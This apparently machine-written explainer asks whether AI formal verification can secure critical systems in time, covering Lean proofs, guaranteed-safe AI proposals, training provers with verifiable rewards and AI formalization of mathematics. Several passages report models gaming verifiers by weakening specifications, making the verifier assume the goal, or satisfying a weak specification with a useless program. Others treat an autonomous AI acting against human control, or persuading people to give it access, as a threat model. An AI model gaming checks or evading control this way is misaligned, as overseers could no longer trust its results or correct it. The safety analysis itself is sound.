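# Will AI Learn to Verify Critical Systems Before It Can Cause Catastrophic Harm?

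## What has to arrive before what

In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a system has a stated property. A test checks a program on a handful of inputs, whereas a proof covers every case included in its model of the system. Engineers have had the method for decades but have seldom used it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, attributes this to the labour involved and the small number of software engineers who could use the tools, and suggests that AI coding agents may remove both obstacles.

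Some researchers argue that if AI can write proofs cheaply, it could secure the software behind power grids, laboratories and AI data centres before other AI becomes able to cause a catastrophe through them. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis on training AI to write such proofs, starts from the fact that AI systems already find and exploit software flaws on their own. The outcome these researchers hope for therefore depends on the order of several events, and the arrival of a capable AI prover is only one of them.

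### A proof about an array

An array is a numbered row of values in a computer's memory. If an array holds 20 values and a program looks up a 21st, the program may read whatever lies beyond the end, and crash or leak a secret. A short property rules this out. Programmers count positions from zero, so every position the program looks up in any array must be smaller than that array's size.

Lean, which is both a programming language and a tool for checking proofs, applies this rule before a program runs. Lean's *Interlude*, a chapter in an introductory textbook, shows how with a list of three animals. A request for the fourth animal does not compile, because it would need a proof that 3 is less than 3. A function that returns the third entry of *any* list does not compile either, since some lists have only one or two entries. The repair is to make the function demand evidence:

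`def third (xs : List α) (ok : xs.length > 2) : α := xs[2]`

`ok` is a proof that the list has more than two entries. Any code that calls the function must supply this proof, which Lean can construct automatically if the list's length is known. With the proof, the lookup is safe however long the list is. According to the Lean documentation, the running program then needs no bounds check, because the compiler has already verified that the index is in bounds.

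On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike, whose code had no such proof, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers across the world, according to the count reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024). CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a read past the end of an array. One file specified 21 input values, but the code supplied only 20. All 12 of the company's automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field, so none made the program read the missing value, as the July update did. An attempt to prove that every read stayed within the array would have failed at that read.

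According to the same report, CrowdStrike also had an automatic validator, which passed the faulty update because it compared the update with the definition that listed 21 inputs. The comparison worked, but it relied on a false premise about the surrounding code. A proof can fail in the same way.

### What the checker vouches for

Lean and Rocq are proof assistants, programs in which people or AI systems write proofs that a computer can check. Both are large and complicated, but users need to trust only a small part of each, the kernel, which accepts or rejects each finished proof. According to the Rocq manual, the tools that help users build proofs all produce an object in one simple core language, and the kernel checks that object. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system produced the proof.

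This makes proofs from AI usable without having to trust the author. However, the Lean manual advises extra care with AI-written proofs that no person has reviewed, and groups them with deliberately misleading ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends that a trusted party write down the theorem first, that the submitted proof run in an isolated environment, and that several independently written kernels check the result. Even then, the manual warns, Lean establishes only that someone has proved a statement, which may not be the one they meant to prove.

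That statement is the specification, a precise account of what the system must or must not do. The array rule is easy to write but weak, because a function that always returned the first animal instead of the third would still satisfy it.

Many of the properties people care about also involve things outside the computer. Suppose a water company wants a guarantee that its control software never lets the chlorine in the supply exceed a safe level. Proving this requires a world model as well as the code. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, which here includes how fast the pumps respond, how chlorine mixes and decays, and how wrong the sensors can be.

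### Two proposals

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, made the early and sweeping case in *Provably safe systems* (2023). The paper starts from the fact that proofs are much harder to find than to check. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, but the paper cites a checker of 300 lines of code that can verify a proof in any area of mathematics, in time proportional to the proof's length. However intelligent a machine becomes, it cannot prove something false, so people could demand proofs even from an AI they do not trust.

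They also have reason to expect the search for proofs to get easier, because language models may be good at splitting a proof into parts that can be solved separately. If a proof has 2*n* steps with two options at each, a blind search faces 2^(2*n*) candidates. Solving two halves separately reduces that to 2^*n* + 2^*n*. For a proof of 40 steps, that is about two million candidates instead of about a trillion.

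Tegmark and Omohundro want to use this to build proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof of its compliance. They list four steps: discover the algorithm, write the specification, generate the code, and prove that the code meets the specification. Humans would keep control of the specification, with help from AI. Hardware would then run only code that came with a proof. In their bioterrorism scenario, a group tries to use AI to design a virus, order the DNA and disperse the result by drone. The plan would be blocked at every stage, because the design software, the computer chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would all require a proof of safety before acting.

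They also argue that no other path gives guaranteed control. A computer has finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there is some way to violate the property, and a powerful enough adversary may find that way. This is right for a mathematical model of a computer. But it does not establish how hard the violation would be to find, or whether the model matches the physical machine, which is the point critics have disputed most.

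Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a broader family of methods. The lead author worked at ARIA, a British research agency that funds a programme on the same lines. A guaranteed safe AI system, in their definition, comes with a quantitative guarantee produced by three parts:

- a **world model**, which must cover all the future effects of the AI that matter to the specification;
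- a **safety specification**, which states the acceptable effects and the acceptable level of risk, ideally after public deliberation;
- a **verifier**, which provides a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

The AI can remain a black box, because its outputs have to pass the verifier before they take effect. The guarantee need not be absolute. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a simple case in which the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy proved safe over *n* steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is only about 37% over a thousand steps.

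The examples need very different world models. One is an AI engineer that infers what old software was supposed to do and rewrites it free of bugs. Its world model is mostly an account of what the old code was for. Another example is a system that screens DNA orders and rejects sequences that could help make a pathogen. Its world model has to relate molecular structure to disease, which is a large part of biology.

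### Why the date matters

Neither proposal could be carried out with the AI of its day. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI for automatically verifying code was not yet powerful enough for their plan. They also cited forecasts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in every area, would arrive in 2027 or 2032, depending on the definition. One way to get verifiable code is to have an AI write out everything it has learned as an ordinary program, but they acknowledged that this might require AGI, and some researchers think that would be too late. As an alternative, they proposed having a different AI study the first one's internal workings and extract the program from them.

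Dalrymple and colleagues proposed to separate the two kinds of capability by training a prover to near-expert level on mathematics and computer science alone, and letting it interact only with a proof checker. Such a system would know little about the outside world and have little ability to affect it. This looks plausible for proofs. It helps much less with world models, since an AI trained on no biology cannot write the account of pathogens that the DNA screen depends on. Dalrymple and colleagues also acknowledged that nobody knew when AI would cross the various thresholds of danger, so they asked for an "anytime" portfolio, in which partial protections that take little effort to build are ready early while the ambitious ones are still under construction.

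A year after the first proposal, strong AI theorem provers seemed likely to arrive only shortly before human-level AI. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) reported that many researchers in the area expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD in about two years, or around mid-2026. It also cited a forecast of human-level AI by 2027. It recommended preparing specifications and plans in advance, so that people could use a strong prover as soon as one was available.

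One reader replied that even with powerful AI help, the programme would need an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project lasting at least five to ten years. This reader accepted that AI would do most of the proving, but worried about changing programmers' habits and replacing infrastructure, especially physical infrastructure. Omohundro answered that programmers would not need to learn verification, only ask an AI to do it, but suspected that the big shift would not come until AI had caused disasters. This concedes a lot, because the protection is supposed to be in place before a disaster happens.

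### Capabilities on each side

"AI that can do verification" covers four different skills, and an AI may have one without the others. In the water company example, the first is specification writing, which means deciding what the controller may never do, including in situations nobody has met yet. The second is autoformalization, which means translating the company's written requirements into the language of a proof assistant. The third is building a world model of the pumps, pipes and chemistry. The fourth is proof-finding, which can begin only once the other three are done. The proof assistant's kernel checks only this last step.

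The dangerous capabilities fall into three classes: cyberattack, help with biological weapons, and autonomous action by an AI against human control. Verified software helps directly against cyberattack because it removes the flaws that attackers use. It guards against biological weapons only at certain points in their production, such as the DNA synthesiser. It can harden the computers that hold an autonomous AI and those the AI might break into, but it does nothing to stop the AI from persuading a person to give it access.

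### The comparison

For any particular system, two dates decide whether protection comes in time:

*protection date* = date of a capable prover + time to write the specification and world model + time to produce the proofs + time to install the result

*danger date* = date of the dangerous capability + time for it to reach someone who would misuse it, or an AI that would act on it

The system is secured in time if the protection date comes before AI can cause catastrophic harm. Work that engineers finish before the prover arrives adds no time afterward, which is the reasoning behind Goldhaber and Omohundro's advice.

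The danger date also depends on what an attacker can already do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pictures each would-be attacker on a ladder with some rungs already in place. AI adds some of the missing rungs but not others. A capability is dangerous to the extent that it completes somebody's ladder, so the same model may bring the danger date forward for a skilled group and leave it unchanged for a novice.

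The timing also depends on who has access to a capability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability first appearing in a leading model and becoming available to everyone the "adaptation buffer". The buffer always runs out, because the cost of reproducing a fixed capability falls quickly, and Toner recommends using that time to build defences. Researchers have now measured the buffer for cyberattack. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, compares the best closed models with the best open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. The 6-7 month figure dates from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listing of October 2026. Two months earlier, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a British government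 institute's estimate of four to seven months. Attackers would get access sooner if they stole a closed model or found a way around its safeguards.

None of this applies to an AI that acts on its own. Nobody has to download or buy it first, so the interval could be close to zero. Toner excludes AI takeover from the buffer argument largely for this reason, noting that societies have long experience with people misusing dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

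In this invented case, a country wants verified controllers in all its water plants. The dates are also invented, but the seven-month spread is the upper end of the measured range.

| Event | Time taken | Date |
|---|---|---|
| A capable prover appears | | January 2030 |
| Engineers finish the specification and world model | 18 months | July 2031 |
| The prover completes the proofs | 3 months | October 2031 |
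| The last plant installs its new controller | 48 months | **October 2035** |
| An AI able to disable such plants appears | | January 2033 |
| The AI reaches a willing attacker | 7 months | **August 2033** |

The prover arrives three years before the dangerous AI, but the plants are still protected 26 months too late. A faster prover would hardly help, since even instant proofs would save only three months. If the prover arrived a year sooner, the plants would still be 14 months late. Writing the specification and world model in advance would save 18 months, leaving a gap of eight. Installation takes most of the time, and cutting it from 48 months to 21 would be enough by itself to protect the plants a month before the dangerous AI arrives. If the same proofs covered a web browser that updates itself in two months, the browser would be safe by December 2031, 20 months before the dangerous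 AI arrives.

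## Why AI improves fastest where answers can be checked automatically

The timetable for the water plants started when a capable prover arrived. Many researchers expect one early because of how developers now train AI. A language model first learns to imitate text that people wrote. Developers then give it problems, let it attempt each one several times, and adjust it so that the kinds of attempts that succeeded become more likely. This is called reinforcement learning. If a program can check which attempts succeeded, the model can practise on millions of problems without anyone reading its answers. Researchers call this version reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described it as the major new stage of training in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

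The kernel of a proof assistant is an unusually good judge. It is automatic and usually quick, and it is very hard to fool.

### How a prover learns from its own proofs

In July 2024 AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, proved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how it learned. The training repeated four steps:

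1. The model receives the current state of a proof in Lean, meaning the facts established so far and the goals that remain. It proposes several tactics, which are short commands that each advance the proof by a step. To prove that there is always a prime number larger than *n*, for instance, a useful tactic names the smallest prime factor of *n*! + 1.
2. Lean runs the tactics and rejects the invalid ones. A search program explores the most promising of the rest, much as a chess program explores moves, until it finds a complete proof or uses up its budget. The kernel then checks the whole proof.
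3. Each accepted proof becomes training data, so the model becomes more likely to propose similar tactics in similar states. The system discards failed attempts.
4. A scheduler picks the next problems. It favours those that the model has never tried or solves only some of the time.

This takes far more problems than people have written in Lean. Hubert and colleagues therefore used a second model to translate about one million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal ones, with many versions of each. Lean experts checked its translations of 50 olympiad problems and judged 60% correct. The errors did little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that AlphaProof could practise proving or disproving. A mistranslated safety requirement for a water plant would be much more serious.

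The work took a lot of computing power. Translation used the equivalent of one Google AI chip running for about 100,000 days, and the main training loop used another 80,000. Each of the three contest problems then needed two or three days of extra training on variants of that problem.

Very hard problems can stall the loop, because a model that never finds a proof has nothing to learn from. In April, the Chinese company DeepSeek got round this by splitting theorems into parts (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*). A large general model outlined each proof in Lean, leaving placeholders for the details, and a much smaller prover attempted the missing pieces one at a time. If it proved them all, the pieces formed a full proof of a theorem that the smaller prover could not prove in one go. The team collected hundreds of these proofs to start the training, and reused the pieces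 as easier practice problems. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro had hoped for this kind of splitting.

DeepSeek's finished model solved 49 of the 658 problems (about 7%) in a benchmark drawn from the Putnam, an American mathematics contest for undergraduates. By May 2026, a newer system called Seed-Prover 1.5 had solved nearly 88% of that benchmark, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*.

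### Many attempts and one checker

A checker makes a model useful even if the model is usually wrong. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a probability *p* of producing a valid proof, and the attempts are independent. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of getting at least one valid proof is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model has a 1% chance of producing a valid proof on each of 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is valid is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. On average, five of the 500 proofs are valid, and the kernel identifies them. Without a kernel, a mathematician might have to read hundreds of plausible but invalid proofs to find a valid one.

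The formula applies to one problem at a time, and problems differ a great deal. Ren and colleagues tested their model on 244 problems, mostly from school contests, with more and more attempts at each:

| Attempts per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.9% |
| 32 | 82.4% |
| 1,024 | 86.6% |
| 8,192 | 88.9% |

If the model had the same 61.9% chance of solving every problem on each attempt, 32 attempts would almost certainly have solved them all. But going from 1,024 attempts to 8,192 added only about six problems, so the model's chance on the problems still unsolved must be tiny. If its chance on a problem is one in a million per attempt, 500 attempts have about a 0.05% chance of solving it, and reaching 99.3% takes about five million.

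Training can help with these problems because it raises *p*, but it also depends on having some successes. A common method compares a group of attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing if they all fail or all succeed. Max Tan's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, gives the probability that a group of *K* attempts contains both outcomes as 1 − *p*^*K* − (1 − *p*)^*K*. For a group of eight, that is 99% when *p* is one half, but only 8% when *p* is 1%. So a model learns most from problems it solves only some of the time, which is why AlphaProof's scheduler favours problems with mixed results. In the method in *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), a model also creates new problems during training. It proposes specifications for programs, tries to satisfy them, and uses the verifier's results to guide its next proposals.

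### Training a model to verify programs

By late 2026 researchers had adapted this loop to software. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs together with their proofs. One example is a function that searches an array for a value *x*. Its specification requires that the answer lie between zero and the array's length, that the entry at that position be *x* unless the answer equals the length, and that no earlier entry be *x*.

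The code is a short loop, but to confirm that it meets the specification, the verifier also needs loop invariants, which are facts that stay true on every pass through the loop. The important one here is that no entry examined so far is *x*. Models are much worse at writing invariants than at writing code.

Rewarding only complete success works poorly here, because at first nearly every attempt fails and all failures score the same. Ma and colleagues instead rewarded the model for the share of required facts that the verifier could prove, with a large bonus for a complete proof. On a benchmark of programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, the untrained model solved 66.1% of the test problems. Training with a pass-or-fail reward raised this to 71.0%, while training with the graded reward instead raised it to 93.5%. The two training runs were otherwise identical, so the difference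 comes from the graded reward's more detailed feedback.

Sun, Yang and Pei (2026) reached a similar conclusion with Rust programs in *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples*. They trained a model to describe a concrete case in which a failed proof breaks down, and then to repair the proof. They also gave it extra credit for establishing basic facts before the facts that depend on them. This added 7.9 percentage points compared with a pass-or-fail reward, so having a checker is only part of what makes a task easy to learn.

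Ma and colleagues also had to stop their models from cheating. A model can get a program through the verifier by weakening the specification, or by making the verifier assume what it was supposed to prove. They added an audit that scores any such attempt below an honest but incomplete one. The audit works because the correct specification is available, so a program can compare it with the model's version.

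### The case for early proof

The best-known version of the general argument is Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), which says that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good answer is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check closely tracks quality, and answers can be ranked from better to worse. Formal proof has the first four almost by definition, and the graded reward of Ma and colleagues supplies the fifth. Wei expected that within a few years AI would solve any solvable problem with all five properties.

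Karpathy made much the same case that November, in a post that Willison also quotes. His test is whether an AI can practise the task, which means it must be able to start over, make many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each. In December the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann applied the idea to verified software. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again.

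ARIA, the British agency, had by then acted on a similar expectation by cancelling a competition to fund a dedicated team that would have built AI for its verification tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, explains that many of the capabilities now seemed likely to arrive "soon by default". He based this on the speed of AI progress in general rather than anything particular to proof, so it is weaker support than it looks.

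If the argument is right, AI should be much better at some tasks than others, and it is. People call this unevenness the jagged capability frontier. The models of early 2026 could do difficult mathematics and programming, yet *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, an account of a talk by Karpathy, mentions that they gave foolish answers about whether to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, even though the car has to be there to be washed. According to MarketNews, Karpathy thinks AI can surpass top experts at checkable tasks while lagging at tasks that need common sense and context.

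In the same talk, according to notes that MarketNews reposted, Karpathy added a second cause, the amount of attention AI companies give a task in training. This matters for verification because AI may improve slowly even at a perfectly checkable task if no company trains on it.

AI also improves at tasks that have no mechanical checker. In 2026 the M3 model from the Chinese company MiniMax passed the human gold-medal threshold on problems from two olympiads, according to MiniMax's *MaxProof*. M3 wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and they were judged by a trained verifier rather than a kernel. A trained verifier can be wrong in ways that a kernel cannot, but M3's results suggest that it can be good enough to learn from. So the head start for checkable tasks may be shorter than Wei's argument implies.

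### Exploits are checkable too

The training loop that teaches AI to write proofs can also teach it to write exploits, so AI may not learn to verify software before it learns to attack it. An exploit is an input or program that uses a software flaw to do something the owner did not intend, such as reading a secret file. An attacker can check an exploit by running it against a copy of the software and seeing whether it returns the file. The test takes seconds and needs no human judgement, and if it fails, the attacker can restore the copy and try again. Writing exploits therefore meets all three of Karpathy's conditions.

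The sampling formula also applies to finding flaws. A personal blog post, *karpathy software 30 talk*, reports second-hand that a model found an unknown flaw in roughly one of every 100 attempts. At that rate, 500 attempts would have a 99.3% chance of finding it. According to the post, the bottleneck was telling real finds from false ones. A working exploit removes this bottleneck, because running it shows whether the flaw is real.

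In some ways the attacker has the easier task. The goal "get the secret file" works against almost any system, whereas defenders have to write a new specification for each one. The attacker also needs to find only one flaw, while a proof has to rule out all of them. But a valid proof that a system has some property rules out every future attempt to break that property, whereas an exploit stops working once someone fixes the flaw. Defenders can also run the attacker's loop on their own software and fix the flaws it finds.

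Attackers cannot practice as easily without a copy of the target. A water plant's control software, for example, may be hard to obtain, and failed attempts against a live plant may alert its operators. A web browser is easier to practice on because anyone can download it and attack it in private.

A model can become good at exploiting software without being trained to do so. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws without explicit security training, and attributes this ability to better general skill with code, reasoning and tools. Training on checkable programming tasks improves the same skills, so AI is unlikely to become good at proving programs correct long before it becomes good at breaking them.

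### Slow checks and missing checks

Biology gives much slower feedback. Wei's example is a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but would take years to test. Laboratory experiments are faster than that but slower than checking a proof. One modest training run in Tan's thesis, on eight processors, called the Dafny verifier about 200,000 times. A laboratory running 100 week-long experiments at once would need about 38 years to produce as many results, and would have to pay for materials and staff throughout.

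This is a reason to expect AI to be slower at discovering new biology by trial and error, but a much weaker reason to expect biological danger to come late, because models also learn biology from text. A model can guide a novice through a published method without needing experiments of its own, so we can't predict when models will give that kind of help from how hard it is to check biological results automatically.

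Automatic checking helps AI learn only some of the skills it would need to act on its own against human control. A program can check whether an agent finished a long task on a computer, so agents can practise persistence and tool use. Judgement is harder to practise, and according to *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a 2026 forum post, some researchers take this as a sign that AI able to work as a research intern is further away, since even peer review often fails to show how much an idea will matter. Whether a skill can be checked automatically also doesn't affect how an AI will choose to use it.

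The most important check that verification lacks is one on the specification itself. Tan trained a model on Dafny tasks, and its average score on unseen tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 out of 1. Tan then read some of the answers. In one task, about packing cowbells into boxes, the specification required only that the answer be at least zero, and the model's whole program was `result := 0`. This met the specification but was useless. Tan then used another AI model to filter out weak and leaky specifications from a wider set of tasks, and the same kind of training ended with an average score of 0.097.

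Ma and colleagues' audit would not have caught this, because the model had changed nothing. The specification was too weak, and no program can check a specification against an intention that nobody has written down precisely.

Translation into formal language is partly checkable. Hubert and colleagues improved their translator by having AlphaProof try to prove that the translator's output was equivalent to an expert's translation. They added successful translations to the training data, which grew from about 7,000 examples to about 70,000. But this check works only for problems that an expert has already translated, and a water company that needs the translator for its own requirements has no expert version to compare with.

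### The order this predicts

Of the four skills that verification needs, proof-finding should therefore mature first, followed by translation. Specification writing and world models should mature later because feedback on them has to come from people or slow experiments. Among the dangers, AI that can carry out cyberattacks should arrive at about the same time as proof-finding, while AI that makes new biological discoveries through its own experiments should take longer.

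We can't predict from this argument when a strong prover or a strong attacker will arrive, or which will come first. The order may depend on which one AI companies choose to train. The argument also doesn't apply to how long people take to install a verified system. If automatic checking made both the prover and the attacking AI arrive a year earlier, the water plants in the invented timetable would be no closer to being protected in time.

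## How machine-checked mathematics caught up with informal mathematics

Mathematics is a good test of whether proof-finding and translation matured early, because AI systems have attempted the same problems with both informal and formal proofs. An informal proof is written in ordinary language, and someone has to read it to judge whether it is right. Lean or another proof assistant can check a formal proof, which is the kind that verified software needs.

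In 2025, formal systems were about a week behind informal ones on school contest problems and much further behind on research. By September 2026, an AI system could translate a 166-page research proof into Lean in less than a day.

### Silver, then gold

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof produced formal solutions to three of the six problems, and AlphaGeometry 2, a companion system for geometry, added a fourth. Google DeepMind (2024) reported a combined score of 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours for all six.

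At that time, models that wrote proofs in a formal language were ahead of models that wrote them in ordinary language. *Seed-Prover* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company ByteDance, cites AlphaProof as evidence that the formal models could solve problems the others could not.

A year later, systems that reasoned in ordinary language had moved ahead. Google's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems this way within the contest's time limit, and Google DeepMind (2025) announced on 21 July that the contest's coordinators had graded the result as gold. A general model from OpenAI reached the same standard. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison, said the organisers had invited the company to a Lean version of the contest about two months earlier, but it declined because it was working on general reasoning in ordinary language.

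ByteDance had formal solutions to four problems by the organisers' deadline of 18 July and finished a fifth afterwards. On 28 July the start-up Harmonic announced five formal solutions from its system, described in *Aristotle* (2025). In calendar time, formal AI reached a gold-medal score about a week after informal AI.

The difference in effort was larger. Gemini worked from the questions as printed, but experts had to rewrite them in Lean for both formal systems. ByteDance's system also needed far more time on three of the problems. For each, it spent days generating thousands of conjectures and trying to prove or disprove them all, then used a few hundred of the results in its final attempts.

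### New results in 2026

An olympiad problem needs few definitions, and Lean's library already contains most of them, but a research paper may rely on a century of earlier work. In 2025 a researcher at Galois, a formal verification company, tried to formalize a 2009 paper about programs that do several things at once. The researcher directed Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, stage by stage. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that the agent completed many hard steps, but the project was half finished and had probably taken longer than it would have by hand.

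Early in 2026, an expert could formalize a short new proof within a few days. The computer scientist Donald Knuth proved that a construction discovered by Claude always worked, and Kim Morrison formalized the proof in Lean within days, according to AI Productivity. By August, formalization and human review could happen at the same time. Anthropic reports that Claude and an employee formalized a new result about the Riemann zeta function while two of the company's mathematicians examined the informal version.

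The clearest measurement of how far machine-checked mathematics has caught up comes from a proof that OpenAI released on 8 September together with a version checked in Lean. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model than the one that found the proof, then took 17 hours to formalize and check it in Lean. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had announced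 related work with Levent Alpöge hours before OpenAI's release, also had Lean-verified proofs.

*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, by the consultant Cook (2026), compares the 17 hours with a 2005 estimate by two specialists that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took about 40 hours. If a research page takes 20 times as much work, people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalize OpenAI's 166 pages. The factor of 20 is a supposition, and the comparison is between hours of human labour and elapsed hours in which many agents may have been running. Without that factor, the old rate still gives 6,640 hours, or more than three years of full-time work for one person.

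In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long any program must take to solve a certain kind of logic problem. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), this result also came with a machine-checked Lean proof, so the public did not have to wait for one.

### Old results in 2026

Most mathematics existed only in informal form, and machine-checked proofs had lagged behind informal ones by decades. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, started a community project to formalize a proof of it, and he held a five-year grant for the work, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat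 by hand says Claude did it*.

In August 2026, 31 years after Wiles's paper, Claude agents formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic counts 13 million lines of Lean in the result. Its timeline, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, states that people wrote none of the mathematics and none of the Lean except the one-line goal, though they sometimes commented on priorities. The agents did adapt 106 files from two earlier human projects, one of them Buzzard's. They worked faster than they expected. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks to complete one major part of the argument, and they finished it that evening.

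The classification of finite simple groups was a much bigger job. Groups describe symmetry, and the classification lists the basic building blocks of all the finite ones. The proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that mathematicians announced the proof in 1983 but filled a known gap only in 2004, with another 1,221 pages. In a Lean community discussion (2024), one contributor thought it hopeless to ask people to formalize something so long.

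One early part of the classification, the Feit–Thompson theorem, had taken 15 people six years to formalize. Between January and August 2026, a team based mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing used AI agents to formalize that theorem and three more. On 3 September, the science reporter 韩 (2026) wrote in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that one member of the team still considered the complete classification a very long way off. The company Axiom Math released a formalization of the complete classification on 26 October. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the agents produced 43.1 million lines of Lean.

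The work also showed that the informal proof had needed checking. Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where its proof had to depart from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. The theorem is true, but its published proof, from 1986, was wrong because it relied on a claim that fails for one particular group (Cook, 2026, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*). Axiom repaired the proof by proving a new theorem with two specialists, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon.

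| Date | Task | System | Form | Time taken | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Olympiad, 4 of 6 problems | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Formal | Up to 3 days on a problem | Translated the problems |
| July 2025 | Olympiad, 5 of 6 | Gemini Deep Think | Informal | Within contest time | Graded the answers |
| July 2025 | Olympiad, 4 of 6, later 5 | Seed-Prover | Formal | Days for the hardest | Translated the problems |
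| July 2025 | Olympiad, 5 of 6 | Aristotle | Formal | Announced a week after Gemini's result | Translated the problems |
| 2025 | Half of a 2009 research paper | Claude Code | Formal | Probably longer than by hand | Directed each stage |
| January–August 2026 | Four theorems towards the classification | FormaTheoria (Tsinghua) | Formal | 7 months | Judged doubtful cases |
| August 2026 | Fermat's Last Theorem | Claude agents | Formal | 11 days | Wrote the goal, commented on priorities |
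| September 2026 | Navier–Stokes | OpenAI agents | Informal, then formal | 88 hours, then 17 hours | Prompted agents and shared ideas between groups |
| October 2026 | Classification of finite simple groups | Axiom agents | Formal | 24 days | Directed the agents |

The waits of 31 years for Fermat and 22 for the completed classification mostly reflect how much work formalization took when people did it. The 11 days, the 24 days and the 17 hours are better measures of AI's speed. These figures come from companies that chose their own targets and announced their successes, so they show what was possible in late 2026 with a lot of computing power, not how long an average paper would take.

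### How autoformalization works

The earlier example, that there is always a prime number larger than *n*, has a proof short enough to give in full. In the textbook proof, *p* is a prime factor of *n*! + 1, where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Dividing *n*! + 1 by any number from 2 to *n* leaves a remainder of 1, so *p* must be larger than *n*.

The translator begins by stating the theorem:

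`theorem bigger_prime (n : ℕ) : ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ p.Prime`

In words, for every natural number *n* there is a natural number *p* such that *n* is less than *p* and *p* is prime. Lean's main library, Mathlib, already defines "prime". But in research, the translator often has to write the definitions too, and a poor choice can cause trouble much later. In the Galois project, one operation turned out to lack a property it needed because of how an earlier definition represented the data. The agent had to replace the definition and rework everything that depended on it.

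Next the translator splits the proof into lemmas, smaller statements that it can prove separately. Here the two lemmas are that every number greater than 1 has a prime factor and that no prime factor of *n*! + 1 can be *n* or smaller. Harmonic's system uses a language model to write an informal proof, rearrange it as a series of lemmas with very short proofs, and then translate each lemma's statement into Lean. Axiom divided its work on the classification into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

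The formal proof must also include steps that the textbook leaves out because any reader can see them. For example, the first lemma applies only to numbers greater than 1, so Lean requires a proof that *n*! + 1 is greater than 1. A long informal proof omits a huge number of such steps. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains about 533,000 small supporting lemmas in addition to its 29,511 main theorems.

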